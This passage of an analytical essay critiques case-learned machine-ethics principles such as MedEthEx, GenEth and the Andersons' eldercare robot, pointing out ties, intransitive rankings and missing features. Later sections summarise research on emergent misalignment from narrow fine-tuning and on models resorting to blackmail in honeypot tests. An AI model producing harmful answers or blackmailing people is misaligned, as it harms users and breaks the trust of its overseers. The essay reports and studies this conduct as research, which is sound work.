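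| Benefit rule: a great benefit is at stake, or some benefit together with harm | Accept | Accept |

MedEthEx learned its particular rule because it is designed to choose clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. The clause built around the chemotherapy case requires the action to score higher than the alternative on nonmaleficence and limits how far it may score below the alternative on autonomy, but sets no condition on beneficence. If the clause also required Δbeneficence ≥ 1, the principle would still fit all four verdicts but would give no answer in the harm-only cases. All of MedEthEx's conclusions beyond the commonsense inference therefore depend on omitting that condition.

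Anderson and colleagues reported that the principle covered the remaining 14 cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result was guaranteed in 12 of them. A program that picked one of the three rules at random would have had a one in three chance of covering the other two cases as well.

The training cases don't establish that harm outweighs benefit, or even rule out the reverse. Under the benefit rule, a great benefit is enough to justify a second attempt even if no harm is at stake, but severe harm is not enough without some benefit. Few people would accept this rule, since it means a health worker should not try again when a confused patient risks severe harm. But they would reject it because of a further judgement, not because of the four verdicts.

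### Choosing more informative cases

Four verdicts could have fixed the whole rule if the ethicist had replaced the chemotherapy case with that of the patient who fears tablets, and had judged that the health worker should try again. By the commonsense inference, the health worker should then try again whenever a refusal is not fully autonomous and any harm is at stake. The verdicts on the antibiotic, virus and facial growth cases determine the rest of the rule. The chemotherapy case was less informative because harm and benefit both favoured a second attempt.

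However, choosing these four cases is easy only for someone who already knows the rule. If the adding-up rule is correct, fixing it takes at least six verdicts, and the benefit rule takes five. An ethicist can still use earlier verdicts to choose each new case. After the four published cases, the tablet case is the best to judge next. If the verdict is to try again, only MedEthEx's rule remains. If the verdict is to accept, a verdict on severe harm without benefit then decides between the other two rules.

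With more duties, the number of verdicts needed can grow quickly. Suppose five considerations can favour a second attempt, each at level 0, 1 or 2. There are then 243 combinations. If the correct rule is to try again when any of the five is above 0, six verdicts are enough. If the correct rule is to try again when the levels add up to at least 5, the ethicist must judge all 51 combinations that total 5 and all 45 that total 4, because none of these 96 verdicts follows from the others. With only two considerations and a required total of 2, the ethicist needs five verdicts.

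These numbers depend on the commonsense inference being correct, which a particularist would deny. Without that inference, each of MedEthEx's 14 unjudged cases would need its own verdict.

### A driving rule that ranks two actions each above the other

GenEth's driving principle shows what can happen when the training cases leave out a conflict. In one training case, the driver is about to hit a person, has not begun to brake and cannot change lanes. If the next lane were free, the car could take control and swerve, saving the person but leaving its lane.

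Staying in lane scores 2 higher than swerving on the duty to stay in lane but, if the person would be badly hurt, 4 lower on the duty to prevent harm. One clause of the principle makes an action preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane, whatever else happens, so staying is preferable to swerving. Another clause makes an action preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on preventing harm, so the principle also ranks swerving above staying.

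Anderson and Anderson describe a principle as sorting actions into ranks, with actions in the same rank equally preferable. A principle that holds in both directions therefore expresses a tie, which they do not treat as a contradiction. But a tie is plainly wrong here, because it allows the car to hit the person.

The fault is hard to see in the paper's informal summary of the principle, which is that staying in lane is important and the car should avoid harming people. Most readers will assume that a person's life matters more, but the clauses contain no such priority.

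The six cases leave most possible combinations of differentials tied in this way. The scales for the five duties allow 18,225 combinations, and the principle holds in both directions for 12,995 of them, or 71%. Many of these combinations would never arise on a road, so the figure does not predict how often a car would face a tie.

The ties also cause trouble when there are more than two actions. Suppose three manoeuvres are equal on every other duty:

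| Manoeuvre | Staying in lane | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 |
| B | −1 | +1 |
| C | +1 | 0 |

A ties with B, because A does better on staying in lane and B does better on preventing harm. B ties with C for the same kind of reason. If the principle sorted actions into ranks, A would have to tie with C. But C does better than A on both duties, and the principle ranks C above A, with no clause in A's favour. Anderson and Anderson's driving principle therefore does not define a transitive ordering, which would let a machine sort its options from best to worst, although they say that a principle can define one.

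This happens because five duties make ten pairs that could conflict, but only five of those pairs conflict in the six training cases. Staying in lane never conflicts with preventing harm in those cases, so the program had no basis for limiting the clause about lanes.

### What it costs to find the missing cases

Anderson and Anderson reply that a principle gives only provisional answers in untested cases, and that more cases will refine it. This is true of the swerving case, because if an ethicist enters it with the verdict that the car should swerve, the program has to narrow the clause about lanes.

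How much an added case narrows the clause depends on its scores. The program raises a minimum only as far as it must, so if staying in lane trails by 4 on preventing harm, the new condition will be Δharm ≥ −3. But the ethicist scored this difference as only 2 in the training case of the person in the road. With that score, staying in lane would still meet the new condition, and the tie would remain. Entering the case with a difference of 2 would instead produce Δharm ≥ −1 and remove both ties. The ethicist therefore has to find the right kind of conflict and the mildest version of it in which the verdict still holds.

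GenEth gives some help with this. According to Anderson and Anderson, it prompts the user for cases in which the opposite action is right, cases that contradict earlier ones, and cases with duties or combinations of duties that the principle does not yet include. A prompt of the last kind could lead an ethicist to the swerving case. Because its rules are explicit, the program could also search its clauses for ties. But 12,995 ties are too many for a panel to judge, so someone would have to group them and decide which could occur.

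Cases from everyday practice would show what occurs, but they would contain few rare conflicts. If a conflict arises in one of every 10,000 situations, a random sample of 1,000 situations has about a 90% chance of missing it. The alternative is to wait until the machine meets the conflict in use, which may lead to a bad recommendation that the health worker ignores if the machine is a medical adviser, or to someone's death if it is a car.

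### Features and duties nobody listed

Adding more verdicts can't fix a rule if the cases are coded without a feature that matters. GenEth can detect a missing feature when a new case has the same scores as an earlier one but the opposite verdict, or when the right action in a case scores no better than the wrong one on any listed duty. If nobody enters such a case, the program applies its existing clauses without indicating that a feature is missing.

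For example, suppose the infection in the antibiotic case is contagious and the patient lives with a small child. MedEthEx scores harm and benefit only for the patient, so the scores don't change, and it still recommends accepting the refusal without another conversation. Many people would think the health worker should at least try again, because the refusal now endangers the child too. MedEthEx cannot take the child into account, no matter how many verdicts it learns from about patients whose refusals endanger only themselves.

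Restricting a program to a narrow domain doesn't prevent this, because a domain defined by the type of decision can involve considerations that the designers' chosen duties don't cover. The contagious patient, for example, still fits the description of the refused-treatment dilemma.

Time is another omission, as Anderson and Anderson acknowledged. They pointed out that the option that looks better now may still be available later, while another cannot wait, and that this should affect the choice. A health worker might lose little by accepting a refusal this evening and raising the subject again tomorrow. But if the treatment works only tonight, accepting the refusal is final. Anderson and Anderson wanted future versions to consider more than two present actions, as well as actions an agent could take later.

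### Using a rule in another dilemma

Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether the MedEthEx principle works in other dilemmas with the same three duties. Its clauses suggest it would often fail. Suppose, for example, that a patient is equally willing to have either of two treatments, and neither causes or prevents harm, but only one would somewhat improve his quality of life. The better treatment scores 2 higher on beneficence, and nothing counts against it.

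The principle nevertheless produces a tie. The clause built around the virus case allows an action to trail by up to 3 on beneficence, provided it does not trail by more than 1 on either of the other duties. The worse treatment meets this condition. In the virus case, accepting the refusal lost some benefit but respected the patient's autonomy. The program's general clause allows the loss of benefit without requiring a gain in autonomy. This caused no problems in the 18 original cases, because autonomy was always at stake in them. The principle produces ties in 151 of the 729 conceivable combinations of differentials.

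The reminder system raises a different difficulty because it has a narrower scale for autonomy, which Anderson and Anderson thought was enough for that dilemma. If the patient who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds used the reminder system, it should notify an overseer, because its clause about harm has no condition on autonomy, whereas MedEthEx recommends accepting his refusal.

Both answers may be defensible. Notifying an overseer puts no direct pressure on the patient, whereas trying again does. But notifying also tells someone else about a decision he may have wanted to keep private, and neither program includes a duty to protect privacy. The duties have the same names in both dilemmas, but the actions affect patients in different ways. A designer who wants to transfer a rule must therefore use new verdicts to check what each score means in the new setting.

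### Broader warnings about learning values

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They cited thought experiments from moral philosophy and findings from moral psychology, the psychology of motivation and neuroeconomics, which studies how the brain makes choices. They worried that a machine could improve itself until people could no longer control it, so its makers would have to give it the right goals beforehand. They recommended basing those goals on ideal preference theories, which start from what people would want under better conditions, such as with fuller information.

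Building an adviser for one medical dilemma is much easier, because people can correct its rule after every mistake and it does not need a complete account of human values. Still, the case of the contagious patient shows that a list of values can be incomplete even for a single type of decision.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares considers systems that learn what to value instead of having it programmed in. He warns that a machine does what it is programmed to do, which may not match what people intended. He also identifies open problems specific to learning values from labelled examples, the general approach the Andersons use. Judged cases spare designers from writing the rule, but they still have to decide how to describe the cases and which kinds of rule the program may learn.

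Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) argues more generally that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of what machines can compute and the complexity of the world. It adds that solving the technical problem alone would not ensure that intelligent systems are good for society.

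This is compatible with the Andersons' work, since they presented their principles as open to revision. A rule that sometimes fails could still be worth using if health workers make more mistakes without it. That depends on how often the rule fails in new cases, which Brundage's general argument cannot show.

### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

MedEthEx gives advice only about refused treatment, so it can only be wrong about that. Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the answers they want. A hospital could fine-tune a model on judged medical cases, but the model would still answer questions on every other subject, and it could also be wrong about those.

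In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to a broad range of questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced this result and tested whether the same effect follows from bad advice in eight other areas: health, law, education, career development, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science.

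For each area, the researchers used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions, then generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each. Fine-tuning on any set of wrong answers made the model significantly misaligned. The bad advice had a stronger effect than the insecure code, which the researchers attributed to how they had generated the advice. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

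That last result matters for learning from experts, because an expert panel's mistakes are more likely to be subtle than obvious. But these training sets contained only wrong answers, whereas a panel would presumably get most cases right, so the comparison does not show how many mistaken verdicts it would take to change a model's behaviour.

Underdetermination may also explain emergent misalignment. Thousands of examples of bad medical advice fit both the narrow rule "give bad advice about health" and the broad rule "give answers like someone who does not care whether people come to harm". The two rules differ only outside medicine, where the training set has no examples, so the model's existing tendencies and the training method determine which rule it comes closer to following.

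*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to persona features, patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a type of character. On this explanation, training on bad advice strengthens a pattern that also affects answers on other subjects. A second explanation is that the broad rule is simpler to learn. The model already has patterns for careless or malicious characters from its training text, so strengthening one may take less change than learning to behave badly only in medicine. The two explanations are compatible, since a persona could be the simple rule the model learns.

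The effect does not always appear. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which is mainly about explaining models' internal activity, fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT, to create misaligned test models. Each was trained separately on risky financial advice, encouragement to take up dangerous sports, and bad medical advice, which produced six models. Half of each training set was ordinary chat conversations.

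The researchers then asked the models ten questions from Betley and colleagues. Only the Qwen model trained on financial advice showed significant emergent misalignment, with 18% (±8 percentage points) of its answers misaligned. The rate was negligible for the other five, including both models trained on bad medical advice.

The researchers concluded that the chat data had suppressed the effect. This is plausible, because ordinary conversations show the model behaving well on other subjects, which is evidence against the broad rule. But all six models' training sets included chat data, so the experiment has no matching models without it for comparison. Ten questions can also miss changes in other behaviour. The rates may be different in current systems, which are well ahead of GPT-4o and the two small models.

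The result suggests that a hospital add ordinary conversations and good answers from other fields to the judged cases. It also means that testing only on medical dilemmas is not enough. MedEthEx has the advantage of not needing these precautions, because it can only apply its clauses.

### What would settle the question

A useful test would measure how often a learned rule is right in new cases that do not simply follow from the training cases. Existing tests are small. METHAD had only 69 cases, and the Ethical Turing Test included only 11 questions from outside GenEth's training cases. Even if those questions had been a random sample, 11 correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 24%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a rule errs in fewer than 1% of new cases, researchers would need to test it on 299 random cases and find no mistakes.

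For the refused-treatment dilemma, researchers could draw real refusals at random from hospital records. Ethicists who had not seen the rule would judge each one from the full story, so they could notice a contagious infection or anything else the scores leave out. The researchers should report separate results for the cases that the commonsense inference settles. In MedEthEx, these made up 12 of the 14 new cases, so a rule could get both harm-only cases wrong and still score 86%.

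Several programs with different built-in preferences should learn from the same training cases, perhaps 4 at first, then 8, 16, 32 and so on. Where they all give the same answer, the choice of program makes no difference. Where they disagree, the panel's verdicts would show which preference works better, and those cases would be the most useful to add. A few cases are enough in that domain if the programs converge on the panel's answers after a few dozen, but not if each new batch reveals another missing feature.

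The researchers could test whether the finished rule transfers by applying it to a second dilemma with the same duties, such as choosing between two treatments, before adding any verdicts from that dilemma. If they used a language model, they would also need to ask it questions unrelated to medicine before and after fine-tuning. They could train otherwise identical models on sets in which 0%, 5% or 20% of the verdicts are wrong, with and without ordinary conversations mixed in. This would show how many expert mistakes it takes to change a model's behaviour outside medicine.

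## How a learned rule chooses actions in situations nobody foresaw

A health worker can ignore a bad recommendation from MedEthEx. When a robot acts on a learned principle, nobody checks the action before it affects the patient, so gaps in the training cases matter more. The Andersons call their method for running such a robot case-supported principle-based behavior. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* describes it as a loop. The robot scores each possible action on every duty, ranks the actions using the learned principle and does the top one. It repeats this as circumstances change.

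The list includes only actions likely to have a real ethical effect on people or their surroundings, such as reminding a resident to take medicine. The robot carries out the chosen action through smaller steps, such as crossing the room, which the designers do not treat as ethically significant.

### Selecting actions instead of vetoing them

Anderson and Anderson stress that the principle determines which action is best in each situation, not just whether an action is acceptable. Ethical considerations can therefore lead a robot to help someone, as well as stop it from doing harm.

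Some other designs only veto actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes an "ethical governor" that Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons. Another part of the system proposes an attack, and the governor blocks the attack if it would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet. A care robot with only a governor of this kind could stay on its charger all day without breaking a rule. In the Andersons' approach, the robot compares charging with visiting the residents, and it chooses to visit once its batteries are full enough.

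A ranking only compares actions with each other, so the robot takes the top-ranked action even if every action on the list is bad, whereas a governor can block them all. The robot also can't choose an action that its designers left off the list. Dennis and Fisher want ethical systems to be able to suggest further actions when the available ones are not good enough. Designers could also combine a ranking with a governor that blocks the top action if it falls below a minimum standard.

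### Two decisions about notifying an overseer

The Andersons built a prototype on a Nao, a plastic humanoid robot just under two feet tall. They believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. Their example is the medication-reminder principle as it stood before the case of the silent patient. Notifying an overseer is preferable to not notifying if any of these clauses holds:

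1. Δharm ≥ 1
2. Δbenefit ≥ 3
3. Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the approach with an imagined care-home robot called ETHEL. ETHEL reminds a resident to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable, but he is busy talking and says he will take it later.

Suppose notifying a nurse scores 0 on harm, +1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, and accepting the delay scores 0, −1 and +1. The differentials for notifying are (0, 2, −2), which satisfy no clause, while those for accepting the delay are (0, −2, 2), which satisfy clause 3. ETHEL therefore accepts the delay and continues its rounds.

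Later, the resident ignores a second reminder. A doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. Anderson and Anderson score not notifying in such a case as −1 on harm and +1 on autonomy, and notifying as +1 on harm and −1 on autonomy. Notifying now scores 2 higher on harm and 2 lower on autonomy, which satisfies clause 1. No clause makes not notifying preferable to notifying, so ETHEL notifies a nurse.

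The principle is the same in both decisions, and only the scores have changed. If nobody had entered the doctor's warning, ETHEL would have kept accepting delays.

### The later eldercare robot

The Andersons then worked with the roboticist Vincent Berenz on a robot that could choose from more actions. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes simulated and physical versions. The robot can take six actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient about medicine, engaging a patient who has not moved for some time, warning the patient that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer, and seeking a task.

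The robot's picture of the world consists of ten perceptions, each of which is either true or false:

- low battery
- fully charged
- time for a medication reminder
- patient reminded
- medication refused
- patient persistently immobile
- patient engaged
- no interaction
- patient warned
- warning ignored

The principle uses seven duties: to honour commitments, maintain readiness, minimise harm, maximise good, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. Readiness is mainly about battery charge. Michael Anderson explains in the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values* that this is an ethical matter because a robot that wastes its battery may be unable to help someone later.

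A decision tree turns the ten perceptions into a score for every action on every duty. The project's ethicist supplied examples of situations with the correct scores, and a program learned the tree from them. Both the tree and the rule that chooses actions are therefore learned, and an error in either can lead to the wrong action. The robot repeats the whole process about ten times a second.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) lists the ten clauses of the robot's principle. The numbers below are the minimum differentials, and "any" means the clause sets no effective minimum.

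| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | any | any | −2 | any | any | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | any | any | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | any | 1 | −2 | any | any | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | any | any | 0 |
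| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | any | 1 | −1 | any | any | −1 |

GenEth adds a clause only when the existing ones miss a judged case, so ten clauses imply at least ten judged cases.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give the scores for a situation in which a reminder appears to be due. Every action scores 0 on harm, non-interaction and immobility, so the table shows only the other four duties:

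| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient, which is also the action the ten clauses select. Compared with charging, reminding leads by 2 on commitments and trails by 2 on readiness. Clause 8 requires a lead of at least 1 on commitments and allows an action to trail by up to 3 on readiness, so reminding is preferable. Seeking a task would do 2 points more good than reminding, but clause 8 allows that gap too. Reminding is preferable to all five alternatives under this clause. No alternative is preferable to reminding under any clause, because each trails by 2 on commitments and no clause allows an action to trail by more than 1 there.

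The scores change if the patient then refuses the medicine. In a worked example from Liao and colleagues, the robot is fully charged and the patient has refused after a reminder. Warning and notifying each score +1 on harm, while the other four actions score −1, so clause 7 ranks both above the rest. Warning scores −1 on autonomy and notifying scores −2, so warning ranks first. The robot should notify the overseer only if the patient doesn't respond well to the warning.

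The Ethical Turing Test of 2014 came before this principle, so its results don't apply here. But a thorough test would be fairly easy, because the robot describes each situation with only ten true-or-false perceptions. These allow 1,024 situations, or 768 if the battery cannot be both low and fully charged. A program could list the robot's choice in each one, and ethicists could judge a random sample and all the situations in which a mistake would be serious.

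### Tracing a choice to a clause and its cases

When the robot reminds the patient instead of charging, its designers can point to clause 8 as the reason, then look up the cases the clause was learned from and who judged them. Anderson and Anderson consider this an important advantage, because the cases support the action as well as the rule. In *Toward ensuring ethical behavior from autonomous systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) argue that explicit principles also make a system easier to audit.

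Liao and colleagues acknowledged that the existing robot could not explain its actions, because much of the necessary information was only implicit in the program. They added a method based on formal argumentation, in which a program works out which arguments survive attacks from other arguments. For example, the argument that the robot should charge rests on the scores for charging. An argument based on the scores for warning and clause 7 attacks it. Nothing defeats this attack, so the argument for charging fails.

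The resulting explanation compares the effects of the two actions, which is more useful to a nurse than a list of fourteen scores. Warning reduces harm with some loss of autonomy, and the principle ranks this above keeping the robot ready. Both actions score the same on doing good, so the explanation omits that duty.

Liao and colleagues left the link between clauses and training cases for future work. That link matters when someone disputes a clause itself. For example, if they think clause 7 gives too little weight to autonomy, they need to know whether ethicists judged a case with a serious loss of autonomy, or whether the program set no limit because no such case had come up.

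### New combinations of known features

When familiar features appear in a new combination, the robot treats the situation like any other. The decision tree supplies scores and the principle ranks the actions, but nothing indicates that the answer goes beyond the cases the experts judged.

Suppose a patient has not moved for a long time and has also refused an important medicine. Engaging him scores 2 higher than notifying the overseer on preventing immobility, but 2 lower on preventing harm, and the two actions are equal on everything else. Clause 1 ranks engaging first, and would do so however much harm was at stake, because it sets no minimum for preventing harm. This may be right if the patient has collapsed and the robot needs to find out whether he can respond, but it is probably wrong if he is watching television and the medicine is for his heart.

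In other combinations, the principle ranks two actions each above the other, because no judged case has settled that conflict. This happens with the scores that Liao and colleagues print for a low battery. Charging scores 2 on readiness and −1 on doing good, seeking a task scores −1 on readiness and 1 on doing good, and the two actions score equally on the other duties. Clause 9 ranks charging higher, but clause 4 ranks seeking a task higher. Liao and colleagues write that the comparisons are the same as with a full battery, but with a full battery only clause 4 applies.

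Anderson and Anderson take a tie between two actions to mean that there is no ethical justification for choosing one over the other, so they would let the robot do either. In this example, charging and seeking a task are tied, but the tie does no harm because warning the patient ranks above both. If the tied actions ranked highest, the robot might go looking for work with a low battery. If it broke the tie at random ten times a second, it might also keep changing direction.

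Sorting can make the problem worse. Suppose the robot could also wait, which scores −1 on readiness and 0 on doing good:

| Action | Readiness | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1 | 0 |
| Charge | 2 | −1 |
| Seek task | −1 | 1 |

Waiting ties with charging, and charging ties with seeking a task. But seeking a task does more good than waiting and is no worse in any other way, so the principle ranks it strictly above waiting. Many sorting programs compare neighbours in a list and leave them in place if they tie. If the list began as waiting, charging, seeking a task, such a program would leave waiting first, and the robot would wait.

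Liao and colleagues prove that their argumentation method and the sorted list always justify the same actions, but the proof assumes that the first action in the list ranks at least as high as every other action, which is not true of waiting here. A simple fix is to compare every pair of actions and rule out any that another strictly beats. With six actions, that takes only 15 comparisons.

### A known feature wrongly perceived

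A robot can apply a sound principle to a false description of the situation. If a speech recogniser mistakes "not now" for a refusal, the robot may warn the patient that it will notify an overseer. Its explanation would cite the correct clause without revealing the mistake.

Liao and colleagues show how a program can catch some errors of this kind. In their example, the robot perceives its battery as both low and fully charged, and also as abnormal. Under one rule, a low battery is not fully charged. Under another, a fully charged battery is not low, provided that the battery is normal. The second rule doesn't apply because the battery is abnormal. The program therefore keeps the perception that the battery is low, discards the perception that it is full, and recalculates the scores.

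This works because someone anticipated that a battery might be abnormal. Without the perception of an abnormal battery, the two battery readings would defeat each other and the program could accept neither. The robot would then have no settled description of its situation, and that would be a good point for it to stop and ask. The method also can't detect a false perception that contradicts nothing else, as with the misheard refusal.

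Little work on ethical robots addresses this problem. Dennis and Fisher found that the systems they surveyed either interpreted evidence in very simple ways or received the facts in a suitable form. They also point out that the eldercare robot's duties vary greatly in kind. A robot can measure its battery charge, but there is no comparable measure of how much good an action would do a patient.

### A feature missing from the vocabulary

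Suppose the patient's room is filling with smoke when a reminder is due. None of the robot's ten perceptions concerns smoke, so the smoke doesn't change the scores, and the robot still reminds the patient to take his medicine. There is no tie or contradiction to alert anyone.

The robot can notify the overseer, which would be a suitable action, but it has no perception that would raise that action's score. In another situation it might perceive what matters but have no suitable action to take. A person would have to notice the failure before GenEth could add the missing feature, and a robot already at work has nobody beside it to do that.

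Designers could add a general perception that something unusual is happening, for example when a camera image differs greatly from earlier ones. Smoke would probably trigger it, but a privacy problem probably wouldn't, because a warning about refused medicine looks the same whether the visitor in the room is a nurse or the patient's neighbour.

### Handing the decision over and abstaining

The eldercare robot already hands some decisions to a person by notifying the overseer, but it does so because notifying ranks highest, not because the ranking is doubtful. It needs a separate test for doubt, and an obvious one is whether actions tie for first place.

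A stricter test would let the robot act only if the commonsense inference from judged cases ranked its preferred action above every alternative. In MedEthEx, only the two harm-only cases would be referred to a person under this test. But the test would cause frequent interruptions, especially with seven duties and few judged cases, and it requires someone to be available. Dennis and Fisher note that an adviser to a committee may have minutes to reason, while a robot that must prevent an accident has almost no time.

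Asking the patient is sometimes better than calling an overseer. In Dennis and Fisher's example, a robot in a smoker's home could check that the person knows the risks and then leave them alone. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) argues that a robot should disobey requests with unacceptable implications, explain why and suggest an alternative if it can. It considers a care-home resident who asks a robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes.

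Declining or waiting can also do harm, for instance if the bag contains an inhaler. In the Andersons' framework, waiting should therefore be an action with its own scores. Liao and colleagues' argumentation method would need a small change to allow this, because it normally builds an argument for an action only if the action satisfies at least one duty. Suppose that waiting scores 0 on every duty, while driving to the charger scores 1 on readiness but −2 on harm because it risks knocking over a frail resident. The principle ranks waiting first under clause 7, but the method builds no argument for waiting, so it can't justify the right choice.

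### What formal verification can establish

Testing examines a sample of situations, whereas model checking, a form of formal verification, checks whether a stated property holds in every state that a model of a system can reach. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied this kind of approach to a robot that simulates the likely outcomes of its actions and then uses a safety and ethics logic to choose an action. The original robot combined its measurements in a weighted sum. To verify the robot, the researchers had to replace the sum with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot would suffer it.

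A later system, ETHAN, chooses between plans for unmanned aircraft in emergencies. Each plan lists the ethical principles it would violate, such as a rule against colliding with people, and a policy ranks the violations. Dennis and Fisher report that model checking confirmed that ETHAN follows its policy, selecting a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) verifies systems including a smart home and a robot that sees a person approaching a hazard.

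These are proofs about a specified policy. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes the earlier work on plans as establishing that an agent selects the most ethical plan available according to that policy. If the policy ranks two accidents in the wrong order, model checking can prove that the aircraft will reliably choose the worse one.

Verification would still be useful for the Andersons' robot. A program could check all 1,024 situations for ties for first place and for actions ranked first even though another action strictly beats them. It could also check requirements that extend over time, such as never notifying an overseer about a refusal without first warning the patient. Such checks would find the faults in new combinations of known features before the robot encountered them.

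They would not find a misheard refusal or a room full of smoke, because the model being checked contains only the robot's own perceptions. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) identifies real-world uncertainty as a difficulty for both formal and informal methods, and recommends combining them. For the eldercare robot, this could mean proving properties of the ranking and testing the sensors with real patients.

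### Training language models on examples, reasons and principles

A language model has no fixed list of perceptions, so a mention of smoke can change its answer even if nobody listed smoke as a feature. Its developers still have to choose what to train it on. They can use examples of the right behaviour alone, add the reasons for it, or add texts that explain the principles. Experiments published in 2026 compared these options.

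For Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, researchers trained models to behave well in honeypots, test situations designed to tempt a model into misconduct. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026), which summarises the work, gives the rates at which the models resorted to blackmail:

| Training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% |
| Examples of correct behaviour only | 15% |
| The same examples, with deliberation about values and ethics | 3% |

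The prompts and final actions were the same in both training sets, so the added deliberation seems to have caused the difference in results. But it also made the examples longer. A third set with equally long but irrelevant reasoning would show whether the content of the reasoning matters.

Both sets closely resembled the test, so the result provides little evidence about unfamiliar situations. The researchers therefore also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, whereas in the honeypots the model itself faces the dilemma. According to *Teaching Claude why*, this training achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text), about one twenty-eighth as much data. The model also did better on a broader, automated assessment of its behaviour. This is better evidence of transfer, although the advice data differed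 from the honeypot data in several ways besides the reasons.

Anthropic's method of model spec midtraining is relevant to the problem of too few cases. It starts from the hypothesis that examples alone don't fully specify how a model should generalise. Before training a model on examples, the researchers train it on documents that discuss the developer's written account of how the model should behave and why. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that this significantly improved adherence to the intended values, including in situations the training had not covered.

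In this method, the documents help select one of the many rules that fit the examples. In MedEthEx, a built-in preference for clauses with few conditions served this purpose. The documents have the advantage that people can read and revise them.

Anthropic found that examples alone were often insufficient for its own models, and that combining them with principles appeared to work best. The tests mostly concerned the models' conduct, not difficult medical choices, and the developers had written the principles themselves. The experiments therefore don't show that a principle learned from experts' verdicts would work better than the verdicts themselves. They do suggest that experts who judge cases for a language model should record a reason with each verdict, as Horty's model of precedent already requires.
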